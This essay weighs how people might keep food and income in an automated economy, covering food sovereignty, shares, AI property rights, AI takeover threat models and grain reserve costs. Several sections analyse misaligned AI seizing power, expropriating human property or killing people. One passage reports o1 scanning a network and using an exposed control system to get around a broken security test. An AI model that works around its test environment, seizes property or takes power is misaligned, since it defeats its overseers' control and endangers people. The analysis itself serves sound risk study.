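Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies could lose interest in ordinary people if AI replaced their labour. They think powerful organisations look after people because people bring in taxes and profits and can threaten those organisations' hold on power through votes or revolt. Schools, roads and fair courts make citizens more productive, which raises revenue for a government that taxes wages. If AI did the work, the same government could fund itself by taxing AI companies, and money spent on citizens would bring no financial return.

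Drago and Laine compare this with the "resource curse", in which countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with diverse economies. They quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared two autocracies, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where most people remained in abject poverty while the president's small circle controlled the money.

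The comparison shows that rulers sometimes, but not always, neglect people they do not need. Eibl and Hertog think autocrats pay for welfare when they fear revolt. Drago and Laine expect that fear to fade, because AI could help rulers detect threats early and cheap autonomous drones could defeat an uprising. They put more hope in democracy. Norway was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. They also cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

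People could fare worse or better in an AI economy than in an oil state. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop their people's skills, and Drago and Laine point out that AI would give them no such reason. But a much richer government could feed everyone so cheaply that even slight concern for their welfare, or a few competitive elections, might be enough to make it do so.

They propose technology that makes AI safer without centralising control, AI that helps people instead of replacing them, and stronger democratic institutions. But the argument also gives people a reason to want their own supplies, because a government with no interest in its citizens would stop paying for things like basic incomes and public waterworks. A household well would keep working through such cuts if its owner could power and repair the pump. A farm is more exposed because it needs roads to reach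 customers and courts to uphold its owner's title, and the government might neglect those too.

### Who would farm, and for whom

Henry Bernstein, a scholar of agrarian change, shares some of the movement's objections to industrial farming but doubts its alternative. In *Food Sovereignty via the 'Peasant Way'* (2014) he argues that the movement treats peasants as one group with common interests, although some employ their neighbours and others have too little land to live on and must work for wages. He also doubts that small farms with few bought inputs and a lot of manual labour can feed the world. He thinks the movement has no workable plan for getting food from such farms to the growing number of people who do not farm.

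Jan Douwe van der Ploeg, a rural sociologist, argued in the same journal that peasants can greatly raise yields by putting more work and care into the land, if others do not take the gains. Philip McMichael, another sociologist, replied to Bernstein in 2015 that food sovereignty is a political challenge to the way corporations and trade rules organise the world's food. He argued that Bernstein judges it too narrowly, as a theory about peasants.

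Neither reply fully deals with the problem of feeding cities. Smallholders have so little of the world's farmland that they could feed cities only after a large redistribution of land, and somebody would still have to run the mills, lorries and shops. Cheap farm robots could remove much of the hard labour that Bernstein worries about, but the farmers would then depend on whoever supplied and repaired the robots, which is the kind of dependence the movement wants to escape.

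The economist Bina Agarwal finds conflicts within the food sovereignty programme. In *Food Sovereignty, Food Security and Democratic Choice* (2014), she observes that a country that aims to feed itself needs farmers to grow food crops, but farmers may prefer to grow something more profitable or to leave farming. In a 2003 Indian government survey, about 40 per cent of farmers said they would choose another occupation if they could. A region that grows only for itself may also leave the rest of the country short of food. Agarwal adds that support for family farms can work against women, because in many families men own the land and women work on it unpaid. Collective ownership may not help them if men make the collective's decisions.

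The movement has at least recognised the problem for women. In 1996 Via Campesina demanded land and credit for them, and the World March of Women's *Women's Declaration on Food Sovereignty* (2007) expressed a desire to change a patriarchal world as well as a capitalist one. Paula Gioia, of Via Campesina's European branch, told Capire that the movement had been "very silent" about wider questions of gender and sexuality until recently. These commitments also have limited reach, since national law and local custom decide whether a woman can keep her plot after a divorce.

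The food sovereignty movement can answer questions about self-sufficiency by saying that peoples may choose how self-reliant to be. But that does not settle whether a country that votes to feed itself may compel a farmer to grow wheat when she wants to grow flowers. If it can, the country has food sovereignty, but the farmer lacks the independence that Widerquist defends. Similarly, if a village feeds only those who work in its fields, the villagers control their food together, but none of them can refuse the work and still be fed.

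Agarwal would keep cooperation voluntary, for example through groups of women who lease and farm land together. A reserve on that model would respect its members' choices, but it would lose capacity whenever members left to do something they preferred, as many probably would in a rich AI economy.

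## The case for owning shares and trading instead of growing one's own

People who left a shared farm in a rich AI economy could live on income from property, as many retired people do today. The economist Robin Hanson made this comparison in *Prefer Law to Values* (Overcoming Bias, 2009). Someone choosing a country to retire in has little work to sell, so she looks for cheap goods, people she likes and laws that protect her savings. Hanson thought humans would be in the same position once robots became vastly more capable than people. He argued that if robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law they used with people, human "retirement income" should buy a comfortable life. By this reasoning, a farm of one's own is a poor investment, and closing an enclave's borders could be dangerous.

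### One field or a share of everything

Suppose the plot in the grain example, which grows 270 kilograms a year, loses its whole crop one year in ten. Its owner averages 243 kilograms but has nothing in the bad years unless she has stored some grain. If she instead owns a hundredth of each of 100 such plots, far enough apart to fail independently, she still averages 243 kilograms, and in about 19 years out of 20 she gets between 227 and 259. A fund that also owns parts of mines, chipmakers and power companies spreads the risk further, and she can use its income to buy food from any region that had a good harvest.

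Shares should also gain more than farms from an AI boom, at least at first. Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that full automation would send nearly all income to the owners of capital, meaning everything productive except labour. In rich countries these owners have historically received 20 to 40 per cent of income, because machines need people to work them. For example, a third hammer adds little when its owner has only two hands. Robots that can swing hammers would remove that limit.

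Land and other natural resources bring in only about 5 per cent of world income. Suppose workers now receive 60 per cent, owners of machines and firms 35, and owners of natural resources 5. Suppose automation then multiplies total income by ten and moves the workers' 60 per cent to the owners of machines and firms. Income from machines and firms would rise 27-fold, while income from natural resources would rise tenfold. A family that kept its fraction of all machines and firms could pay ten times as much for food and still buy more than before. But to keep that fraction, it would have to reinvest part of its income, since much of the growth would consist of new machines.

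Trammell and Patel note that the price of a typical American house buys more than 400 acres (160 hectares) of pasture in Montana, so ordinary land is not yet scarce. They think it might become far more valuable if solar panels and robot factories began to fill the world, and that nearly all income might then go to the owners of natural resources. Korinek and Stiglitz worry about this outcome. A shareholder could sell shares to buy land before then, or choose a fund that owns farmland, but she would be bidding against others who had grown rich from the same boom.

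Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that anyone can own a share of everything. Landed aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began, yet they lost their dominance within one or two centuries, in many countries peacefully. Most of the growth came from new firms, which often started with a small loan and reinvested their profits. Today's index funds mostly hold established public companies, and small investors struggle to buy into the start-ups that may replace them. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent.

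If humans start out owning the whole economy and lose 1 per cent of their share to AIs in each round of growth, they own 37 per cent after 100 rounds. But if the economy grows by 10 per cent a round, their holdings are by then worth about 5,000 times as much as at the start. Beren accepts that people could live far better than now while their share shrinks towards zero. They could still be outbid for land and energy as it shrinks.

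### Why AIs might respect human property

Shares have value only while companies and courts honour them. In a separate essay, Patel argues that if AIs outcompete people economically, humanity's entire stake in the future depends on today's laws, contracts and property rights surviving. The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, objects that forecasts of human shareholders take this survival for granted. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding writer on AI risk, who compares holding a legal title against a superintelligence to waving a card that says "I OWN YOU" at the sea.

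In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi, who works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, tries to explain why AIs would respect human property rights. Assadi proposes that AIs with lasting goals should be free to earn wages, own property and make contracts. Their savings would then fall under the same law as everyone else's. If some AIs took everything humans owned, the others would have reason to fear being next and would work and invest less, leaving the thieves with more property but a poorer economy to use it in.

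Assadi gives the example of Alaska, which he estimates has about $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily defeat them in a war. Goodwill explains some of their restraint, but he thinks the main reason is that taking everything Alaskans own would destroy trust in property everywhere else.

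Assadi's example of a government that seized property on this scale is Soviet Russia under "war communism", between 1918 and 1921. The Bolsheviks took over industry without compensation, requisitioned peasants' crops and banned private trade. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview from February 2026, he says that industrial output fell by 80 per cent, the grain harvest by 40 per cent and urban wages by about two thirds. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so expropriation caused only part of these declines.

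The Bolsheviks took property from people whose work the economy needed, which makes them an imperfect guide to AIs that no longer need human work. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, raised this objection. He argued that property rights are useful because they encourage people to produce things, and idle humans would produce nothing. AIs could therefore limit property rights to those who contribute, and any AI with a job could still feel safe.

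Assadi replied that AIs will become obsolete too. An older system may still earn wages when others propose to dispossess humans, but it can expect newer systems to replace it one day and leave it living on its savings, as humans do. A rule that allows property to be taken from those who are no longer useful would threaten it too, so it has reason to oppose the rule from the start.

Filan then asked about AIs so advanced that nothing would ever replace them. Assadi suggested that weaker AIs might strike or demand higher wages if the strongest ones seized human property. In Filan's example the weaker AIs do 40 per cent of the work, so a strike would be expensive. But the strongest could seize the weaker ones' computers and use them to run copies of themselves. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could wreck the computers first, and that small models may always be the cheapest choice for simple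 jobs. Both men left open how well computers could be protected.

The way people treat animals is a harder test of the argument. Filan observed that fear of setting a bad example for AIs does not lead people to spare pigs. Assadi granted this, but said that most people have never thought about the example they set, whereas AIs will know that more capable successors are coming. Humans, unlike pigs, also take part in a shared system of rules. Assadi compared them to a man selling ice cream on a beach, whose stock Amazon does not take even though its internal systems are far beyond him.

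General respect for property might still break down if many AIs were each slightly tempted to violate it. Filan suggested a 0.5 per cent chance that any given AI would try to expropriate some property. With 200 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one tries is 63 per cent, and one success could encourage others. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, though he thought AIs might police each other.

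He accepts that his argument fails if a single AI, or a closely coordinated group of AIs, quickly outgrows the rest of the economy and needs nobody else. Largely for this reason, he told AXRP that the risk of an outcome like human extinction or enslavement would be 5 to 10 per cent even if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they did not. The law currently treats AIs as the property of the companies that make them, so they have no savings to protect.

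### Peace through trade in human work

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AIs to own property and make contracts, but they expect peace to come from the trade that this allows. They begin with the present law, under which a company may shut down an AI that pursues goals of its own, and the AI has reason to prevent it. Each side can attack, meaning that it tries to disable the other permanently, or leave the other alone. Their model gives these payoffs:

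| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of nothing against an attacker. Both sides therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if both had stayed peaceful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises with any payoffs ranked in the same order.

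Contracts change the ranking of the payoffs because both sides gain from each exchange. Humans might provide computing power, for example, and receive a cure for a cancer. Suppose such trade adds 2,500 to each side's payoff as long as neither attacks. Peace then yields 5,500, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. Attacking would still be the best response to an attack, so trade keeps the peace only if each side expects the other to keep it.

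The trade also has to last. Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage could keep human work worth buying for longer than many people expect. But in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Filan imagined an AI that wants someone to sweep around its server racks but finds it harder to explain which parts the broom may touch than to sweep there itself. Salib agreed that such difficulties can prevent trade, and that an oversupply of labour could push wages almost to zero.

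Salib said his argument requires that neither side can see an obvious end to the gains from trade. Suppose that trade brings each side 100 a year for 25 years, and that a surprise attack becomes worth more than peace once only 2,000 of future gains remain, which happens after five years. A side that foresees this has reason to strike even sooner. Salib hopes that laws made while trade still favors peace could shape what comes later, for example by letting AIs keep their rights only if they accept rules that slow further AI progress.

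Assadi's argument does not require AIs to want any human work, which matters for people who plan to live on shares. When a shareholder spends a $100 dividend on food, the firm that sells it gains a customer, but the AI economy as a whole only gets back the $100 it paid her and gives up the food. It would lose little if she stopped buying, whereas losing a useful worker would reduce its output. People who live on property alone must therefore rely mainly on AIs' fear of being the next to lose their property.

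### What an enclave gives up

Trade does not protect an enclave that neither buys nor sells. In Salib and Goldstein's model, the enclave and the AI economy still face the payoffs that applied before trade, under which each side does better by attacking. They suggest that mutual gains from trade may explain why countries that depend on each other economically go to war less often than "hermit" states. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because governments that expect a war may cut their trade beforehand, and because trading countries usually need something from each other, which may not be true of AIs and humans.

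Assadi's argument is more favourable to enclaves. He says that the security of property does not depend on direct trade, so the owners of a self-sufficient valley with a recorded title should be as safe as shareholders. But he thinks expropriation is more likely when a powerful and sharply separate society of AIs suddenly meets a human one than when the two have developed together in the same organisations. An enclave that ran its own courts and land registry would be closer to the first situation. AIs could seize it on the grounds that it had never joined the common system, without alarming other owners.

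Taking shares from human investors would be harder to pass off as an exception to property rights than taking their land, because AIs would own shares in the same companies. But taking shares would require only a change to a register, while somebody would have to go and occupy the land. Zvi thinks AIs might well coordinate to take human property while respecting each other's, as powerful groups have often done to weaker ones.

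Patel argues that AI-run firms could build their own civilisation in the desert, but would grow much faster by leasing factories and buying power from humans. Firms that traded would therefore outcompete those that left, provided human rules were not too burdensome. By the same reasoning, a human enclave that made everything for itself would fall further behind each year and have less to offer if it later wanted to trade.

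Food sovereignty campaigners would answer that dependence invites exploitation, and the example of the town with a single food supplier supports their view. Salib and Goldstein's model does not contradict this, because humans in it are safer when AIs need them. A population that bought all its food and sold nothing that AIs wanted would be easy to overcharge, and trade would do little to keep it safe.

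Respect for property does not prevent exploitation either, since a supplier can charge $10 for food that costs it $1 without stealing anything. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that a far more intelligent AI could respect property in name and still get people to sign theirs away in legally binding agreements. A ban on sales would protect a farm against that, and a government could protect shares in the same way by giving people fund units that they may not sell or pledge.

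The argument against separation therefore applies only to closed borders. A community could own wells and enough farmland to survive a refusal to sell, and still trade every day under shared laws. It would need some money in any case, for instance to pay a land tax. In the earlier example, an AI system would pay $1,620 a year to rent a plot whose crop is worth $810. If the government taxed half of that potential rent, the owner would owe $810, the value of her whole crop. If she had a dividend to pay the tax, she could keep both the plot and the food.

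### Owning enough, and having somewhere to spend it

Dividends protect only people who own shares. Trammell and Patel report that 42 per cent of Americans owned no stock in 2022, and that about a quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that income from capital will continue after wages end, but that by default only "a small fraction" of humans will own any capital. Poor countries could not make up the difference with their minerals and land, because even if they owned all the world's natural resources, these would probably bring them no more than 5 per cent of world income for a long time.

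But shares are much easier to hand out than farms. A government can credit every citizen with units of a national fund without moving anyone to the countryside or teaching them to farm. Norway's oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen, so a 4 per cent return could pay each of them about $33 a day. Few governments have a comparable fund, so most would have to raise the money through taxes. In Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, Salib and Goldstein propose taxing large fortunes whether humans or AIs own them. Zvi thinks a very small tax would keep everyone comfortable in such a rich world, if people still had enough control to collect it.

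A tax on capital could be difficult to collect because investors can move their money abroad. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal holdings in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If she sends all new investment to the other country and earns 5 per cent a year, she has twice as much there after around a decade. At a return of 100 per cent, which they think possible in an automated economy, this takes a year. They conclude that the tax would need strong international agreement.

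Patel compares taxes on AIs to the taxes that support retired people. He estimates that Americans with six-figure incomes pay roughly a fifth of their income to support the old, mainly because emigrating or breaking the law would leave them worse off. But retired people can vote, and most workers expect to retire. A critic replying beneath his essay says that groups that lost all their economic power have rarely, if ever, kept their political power.

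Shareholders also depend on companies to pay them. Beren notes that investors with money in many firms know far less about each one than its managers do, and AI managers would widen the gap. A company may lawfully keep its profits instead of paying a dividend, so an AI-run board could leave its human owners with valuable shares and no income from them. They could sell shares to buy food, but would own less each year.

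Even a good income buys little when there is only one seller. If the town's supplier charges $10 a day for food that costs $1 to produce, it makes $9 a day from each customer. Townspeople who owned the whole company in equal shares would get the $9 back as dividends, so the high price would not hurt them. If they owned a tenth of it, they would each get back 90 cents. A broad fund would spread the profit among holders everywhere, so the town would receive hardly any of it. The townspeople would do better to pool their money and start a rival farm, if they could still buy land and machinery and had enough stored food to last until the first harvest.

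## The case that no reserve outlasts a stronger party's wish for it

Shares, land titles and bans on sale protect people only while someone enforces them. Korinek and Stiglitz concede in a footnote that their human reservation assumes superintelligent AI will not use its powers to "abrogate these property rights". In another footnote, on ownership of the AI systems themselves, they suggest that people might keep control by threatening to turn off the computers while people and AI are fairly close in intelligence. If the gap grew too large, they add, people would be like a two-year-old trying to enforce property rights against adults.

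A two-year-old who inherits a house can keep it because trustees look after it and courts stop other adults from taking it. If no court would help her, she would lose it to any adults who wanted it. By the same reasoning, the amount of land people hold may matter less than who protects their title. Some writers on AI risk go further and argue that once AI systems can take whatever they like, people will keep each farm, granary and fund only until an AI system has a use for it.

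### Whether AI would spare the Earth

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would not spare the Earth just because the solar system holds vastly more energy and raw material. He imagines AI systems surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. If they left a gap for the light that reaches Earth, they would give up about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's output. The same fraction of a $170 billion fortune like that of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77. Arnault can easily afford that, but he does not send $77 to everyone who would like it. Yudkowsky reasons that an AI that did not care about people would likewise have no reason to accept even a tiny loss for their sake.

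Yudkowsky also doubts that people could buy the sunlight. Arnault would pay $77 for a biscuit only if he valued it that highly and couldn't get one for less elsewhere. Similarly, to buy the Earth's sunlight, people would have to use it to make something that AI valued more than whatever AI could make with the same light.

The argument requires only one AI that wants all the sunlight, and Yudkowsky thinks companies will build one because unambitious systems earn less. In his example, if an OpenAI system escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. He also describes a security test in which o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, had to break into a program that had never started because of a fault in the test. o1 scanned the network, found an exposed control system and used it to start the program with a command that printed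 the answer. The incident shows that training can produce a model that works around obstacles. It is weaker evidence that AI will want unlimited energy, because finding the answer completed o1's task.

On the online forum LessWrong, one reader of *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* objected that Arnault does give to charity. Another put his gifts at around $100 million, more than a million times $77. A third replied that rich donors choose their own causes, so Yudkowsky's point still holds. The first reader also wanted Yudkowsky to answer Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who argues that superintelligent AI might care a little about what happens to people. Even that slight concern may be enough if sparing them takes few enough resources. A trillionth of the world's yearly output is about $100, and people already spend far more than that on protecting whales.

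Ryan Greenblatt develops this reply in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks keeping people alive would set the AI back mainly by delaying its industrial expansion, probably by less than a month. In the long run, the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources within its reach. He gives an 85 per cent chance that AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because of preferences it picked up in training or because others, such as aliens it might meet, would reward it. But he also sees about a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive would not be enough, for example because the AI was impatient or several AIs were racing one another for resources.

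Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs (ones that work against their developers' intentions) seized power, about half of all people would die on average, and humanity would go extinct in about a quarter of cases. He attributes about 15 percentage points of that quarter to industrial expansion, 5 to the takeover itself, and 4 to a desire to kill or drastically alter people. He describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, because people would fight back instead of dying passively as industry spread.

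Greenblatt agrees with Yudkowsky that an all-powerful AI with no reason to keep people alive would end up killing them, but they disagree about what goals AI will have. Yudkowsky expects training to produce goals that give no weight to people, including at least one that more energy would always serve. Greenblatt and Christiano think AI could easily retain some slight regard for people. One reader who found Greenblatt's reasoning sensible still put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, though this is a guess about systems that nobody has built.

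Even if Greenblatt is right, people could survive and still lose their land. He points out that an AI with only slight concern for people might boil the oceans and keep them alive in a shelter, because that takes fewer resources than preserving the Earth. Farming would be an especially inefficient way to feed them, since solar panels would collect far more energy from the same fields. Such an AI would have reason to feed people from factories and use the fields for something else. One LessWrong reader similarly distinguished caring a little from caring enough. An AI willing to pay $1 for a person's survival would not save her once food and breathable air had become expensive manufactured goods.

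### Seizure and the Tasmanian case

Farmland and wells are easy to find and impossible to move, so a stronger power could take them. The owners might still inflict losses on it. In his interview with AXRP, Assadi said weaker groups have often done serious damage through insurgency even when they lost. Filan, the host, suggested that AIs might also be much better at security.

Assadi thinks the British settlement of Tasmania is the closest historical parallel to the conquest that people fear from AI. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago. In his account, its small population then had no outside contact for roughly 10,000 years and lost some of its technology, presumably because the few people who knew a craft died without passing it on. By about 1800 the Tasmanians had much worse canoes than mainland Australians and may have lost the ability to fish or to light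 new fires, though he notes that some of this is disputed. They lived in family bands, with no central government to negotiate for them. Settlers and Tasmanians killed one another in scattered fights until few Tasmanians remained, and the British moved survivors to a smaller island, where most of them died. Descendants of Tasmanian women and European seal hunters are still alive.

Few enclaves in history have been as complete as Tasmania. Its people had supplied all their own food and water for thousands of years, but this did not protect them when a far stronger group wanted the land. If Assadi's account is right, isolation had also made them weaker. He stresses that their situation differed from the future he expects with AI, because the gap in capability was enormous from the start and the two peoples had never shared a system of property. Filan pointed out that the gap between AI and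 people will presumably become just as large. Assadi agreed, but he expects that people and AIs will have lived under the same property law for a long time by then.

Assadi also argues that conquerors seldom take everything. The Mexican city of Tlaxcala kept some of its lands under Spain, and the royal family of Hyderabad kept its titles and estates throughout British rule in India. The Mongols reportedly planned to kill the population of conquered China and turn the fields into pasture, until their adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the farmers instead. But these conquerors gained something by leaving people in place. The Mongols collected taxes, and the Spanish found Mexico easier to govern through its own nobles. The settlers in Tasmania wanted the land and had little use for the people on it. If AI did not want human work, people who lived on their own crops would be closer to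 the Tasmanians' position.

Assadi thinks future wars and revolutions might also take only some human property, in which case the size of a reserve would matter. Growing one person's grain takes about 0.07 hectares. A community with the present world average of 0.19 hectares of cropland per person could lose half and still grow enough grain for everyone, while one that started with the bare minimum would go hungry after any loss. Neither community could stop the same power from returning to take the rest.

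### Losing a reserve without a seizure

A government run by AI could tax people off their land while respecting every title. In the earlier example, a tax of half the potential rent equaled the full value of the plot's $810 crop. If AI industry grew until someone would rent the plot for $16,200 a year, while the price of grain stayed the same, the tax would rise to $8,100, ten times the value of the crop. A city flat could become just as unaffordable if its floor could hold server racks. An owner whose dividends did not keep up with rents could not pay the tax. If the law also forbade her to sell, her debt would grow until the government forgave it or took the land. A ban on sales would therefore need a matching tax exemption, and a later government could repeal both.

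The danger of the tax depends on who receives the revenue. If the government shared it equally among people, anyone with an average holding would get back at least as much as she paid. If AIs controlled the budget and spent the money on themselves, the tax would steadily move land to them. Other AIs might find the tax less alarming than a seizure, because those with well-paid work could afford it. Older AIs living on their savings would be as exposed as humans, which would give them some reason to oppose it.

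Damage from outside can ruin a reserve even if nobody wants the land. Neighbours' wells can drain the aquifer beneath it, and heat produced elsewhere can warm it. The Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, while human energy use is about 19. Ten doublings would raise that use to about 19,000 terawatts. If the extra energy came from fusion, or from collectors in space beaming it down, it would add about 16 per cent to the heat the planet has to shed. The Earth would warm by roughly 10 degrees Celsius, before counting feedbacks such as melting ice. An enclave's farmers could have clear title to their fields and still lose the harvest unless a court or treaty could limit what others did far beyond their borders.

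Owners might also give a reserve away because an AI persuaded them to. A reader discussing Yudkowsky's essay asked whether people could run a society that respected the property rights of dogs. It would be hard to confirm that a dog had agreed to a sale and that nobody had cheated it. The reader suggested accepting that people would quickly lose everything in this way and giving them a basic income, so that the loss was never permanent. The income would keep them fed but leave them dependent on whoever paid it. Even a ban on sales would not stop an AI from arguing that the ban should be repealed, or that owners should let the well and the tractor fall into disrepair because bought food is so cheap.

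### Enclaves with AI as their guard

If people could not defend a reserve against AI, they might ask AI to defend it for them. *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, a LessWrong post signed "kh", asks anyone who lets AI improve itself or build its own successors to give every person now alive the choice of a world without AGI. "Fooming" is slang for runaway self-improvement. kh proposes setting aside a galaxy that nothing outside can affect, where AI does nothing except enforce a ban on AGI. People who chose it would wake up on a planet as much like Earth before AGI as possible. Under the proposal, AI must not manipulate anyone into choosing it, and ideally the question would go to each person as she was before AGI existed. Nobody would intervene if the residents set up a dictatorship or killed themselves with engineered germs.

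A galaxy would be a modest request, since kh estimates that there are about ten reachable galaxies for each living person. A hundred people could have one to themselves even if each had only a thousandth of an equal share. Enforcing the ban would be harder. The AI would probably have to stay more capable than the residents for ever. It would also have to decide what the ban meant, for example whether people could gradually add machine parts to their brains. Even if the residents grew all their own food, their way of life would depend entirely on the judgement and restraint of an AI they could not overrule. kh also suggests a ban lasting 100 or 1,000 years, which would at least be easier to define.

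kh puts the chance of such an outcome below 1 per cent, expecting AI companies to create systems that disempower everyone, and would rather ban AI development. The request is mainly a test for people who would trust an AI to improve itself. They should ask whether it would still honour a precise promise to humans after trillions of years of change.

*AI 2040* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, sets its protected territory on Earth and at a much earlier date. The group calls the scenario Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Even so, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Greenblatt is one of the six authors named in the *AI 2040 Plan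 A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum.

*The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* quotes the scenario's division of the world in 2036 into three parts. Industrial zones contain gigantic mines and city-sized robot factories. "Arcologies" are tall complexes of homes and shops surrounded by nature. The other 99 per cent of the world is historic and nature preserves, where Paris and Yosemite look much as they did in 2025 but have more tourists.

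One per cent of the world's land is about 130 million hectares, an area the size of Peru. Solar panels covering all of it, at 5 watts per square metre, would supply about 6.5 terawatts, a third of the power people use now. An economy that doubled every year would soon need far more. The preserves therefore depend on other energy sources and on moving most industry into space, as the scenario envisages. That move would also keep most of industry's waste heat away from the Earth.

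One question in the critique is how so much land came under protection, when nature reserves now cover about 18 per cent of land and the world is struggling to reach 30 per cent by 2030. If people simply moved away to cheaper and livelier places, buildings would decay and paths would disappear, because preserves need constant upkeep. If governments planned the change, they would have to decide whose neighbourhood became a warehouse and what to do about residents who refused to leave. If they left it to the market, the richest communities would probably get their own surroundings preserved. AI might not solve these problems, since much of the knowledge of how to look after a place exists only among the people who live there.

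Some commenters on the critique found the map more plausible. One observed that zoning rules already make most inhabited places a kind of preserve, at least compared with the speed of building in the new industrial zones. Another doubted that AGI or early superintelligence would need more than 1 per cent of the planet's surface, and noted that farming, the largest use of land, could move indoors.

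Moving farms indoors would free land for nature but could make people more dependent on suppliers. The passage about the preserves does not specify who owns the fields or whether residents may farm them. A village could keep its old streets and meadows while buying all its food from a factory in an industrial zone. The preserves could serve as a productive reserve only if residents also had rights to the soil and water, and enough practice to use them.

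### When a reserve would still help

In Plan A, governments can still make and enforce rules in 2036. A reserve can then protect people from rising land prices, overcharging suppliers and the loss of services to human customers. These threats come from ordinary markets, and the reserve's owners can go to court if someone breaks the rules. A hostile AI that could defeat every government would make the owners' legal rights worthless, however large the reserve.

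AI could also attack people without winning outright. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt warns that failed attempts to take power could kill many people, and that weaker AIs might kill more because they would find it harder to win. Such a conflict could cut off a village's electricity and imported food for months even if no one wanted its fields. Stored grain and a well with a hand pump could then save lives, unless the attack had poisoned or infected the people who relied on them.

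A reserve's value therefore depends on which danger is more likely. Suppose a community sees a 10 per cent chance of losing affordable food through markets under working law, and a separate 10 per cent chance of losing it to a hostile AI that nobody can resist. A reserve that always works in the first case and never in the second cuts the total danger from 20 per cent to 10. If the chances are 1 per cent and 19 per cent, the same reserve cuts it only to 19. The community would then do better to spend its money on preventing the takeover, for instance by campaigning for a treaty to shut down superintelligence development everywhere, which Yudkowsky favours in his MIRI essay.

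## What stored reserves cost and how long they last

A year's grain for one person is cheap to buy and fairly cheap to keep. The 270 kilograms would fit in two oil drums and cost $81 at the 30 cents a kilogram used in the earlier examples. Real prices vary around that level. *Beredskapslagring av matkorn* (Landbruksdirektoratet, 2023), the Norwegian agriculture directorate's plan for a national grain reserve, gives import prices for bread wheat of 2.32 to 4.37 kroner a kilogram between 2020 and early 2023, or roughly 22 to 42 US cents.

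The yearly cost of holding grain consists of interest, storage and losses. An owner who could have earned 5 per cent on her $81 gives up about $4. The directorate puts silo rent at 180 kroner a tonne and administration at 15, which comes to $5 for one person's grain. It also allows 1 per cent for losses, or 80 cents. The total is about $10 a year, or 12 per cent of the grain's value.

That rent is for existing silos. Norway has too few, and new round steel ones cost 3,800 to 8,750 kroner per tonne of capacity, depending on size. The directorate expects storage firms to recover the building cost through their fees, and it proposed 25-year contracts because firms do not want to be left with empty silos. It estimated that a reserve of 82,500 tonnes would cost 43 to 58 million kroner a year to run. At that rate, one person's grain would cost $13 to $18 a year before interest.

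A year's grain for everyone would be about 2.2 billion tonnes, roughly three quarters of the world's annual cereal harvest. It would cost about $660 billion to buy and at least $80 billion a year to hold. Buying it quickly would raise food prices for everyone. The world already carries over about 900 million tonnes of cereals from one season to the next, enough to supply everyone's calories for about five months if none went to animal feed.

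### Coverage, rotation and release

Governments usually measure a reserve in days of coverage, which is the stock divided by daily use. One person living on grain alone eats 0.74 kilograms a day. If half of normal supplies keep arriving, a reserve lasts twice as long as it would with none.

A figure for how long a reserve will last can mislead when it covers a single product. Norway's 82,500 tonnes of bread wheat equal three months' consumption, but that is only about 15 kilograms a person, which would last 20 days as a complete diet. The directorate intends the reserve to supplement Norwegian farming and trade while people adapt.

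Storing a normal diet costs far more than storing the same calories as wheat. Norway's agriculture minister estimated that three months' food for the whole population would cost about 50 billion kroner, before any spending on warehouses or transport, in a letter printed with the parliamentary committee report *Innst. 392 S (2025–2026)* (2026). Wheat with the same calories would cost about 1.4 billion kroner, but people would have to eat little else and would need mills and ovens. Iraq had 5.5 million tonnes of wheat in 2025, enough for a year, but imported about $750 million of flour annually because it lacked silos and mills, according to Swissinfo's *Does your country have enough food reserves to withstand a crisis?*.

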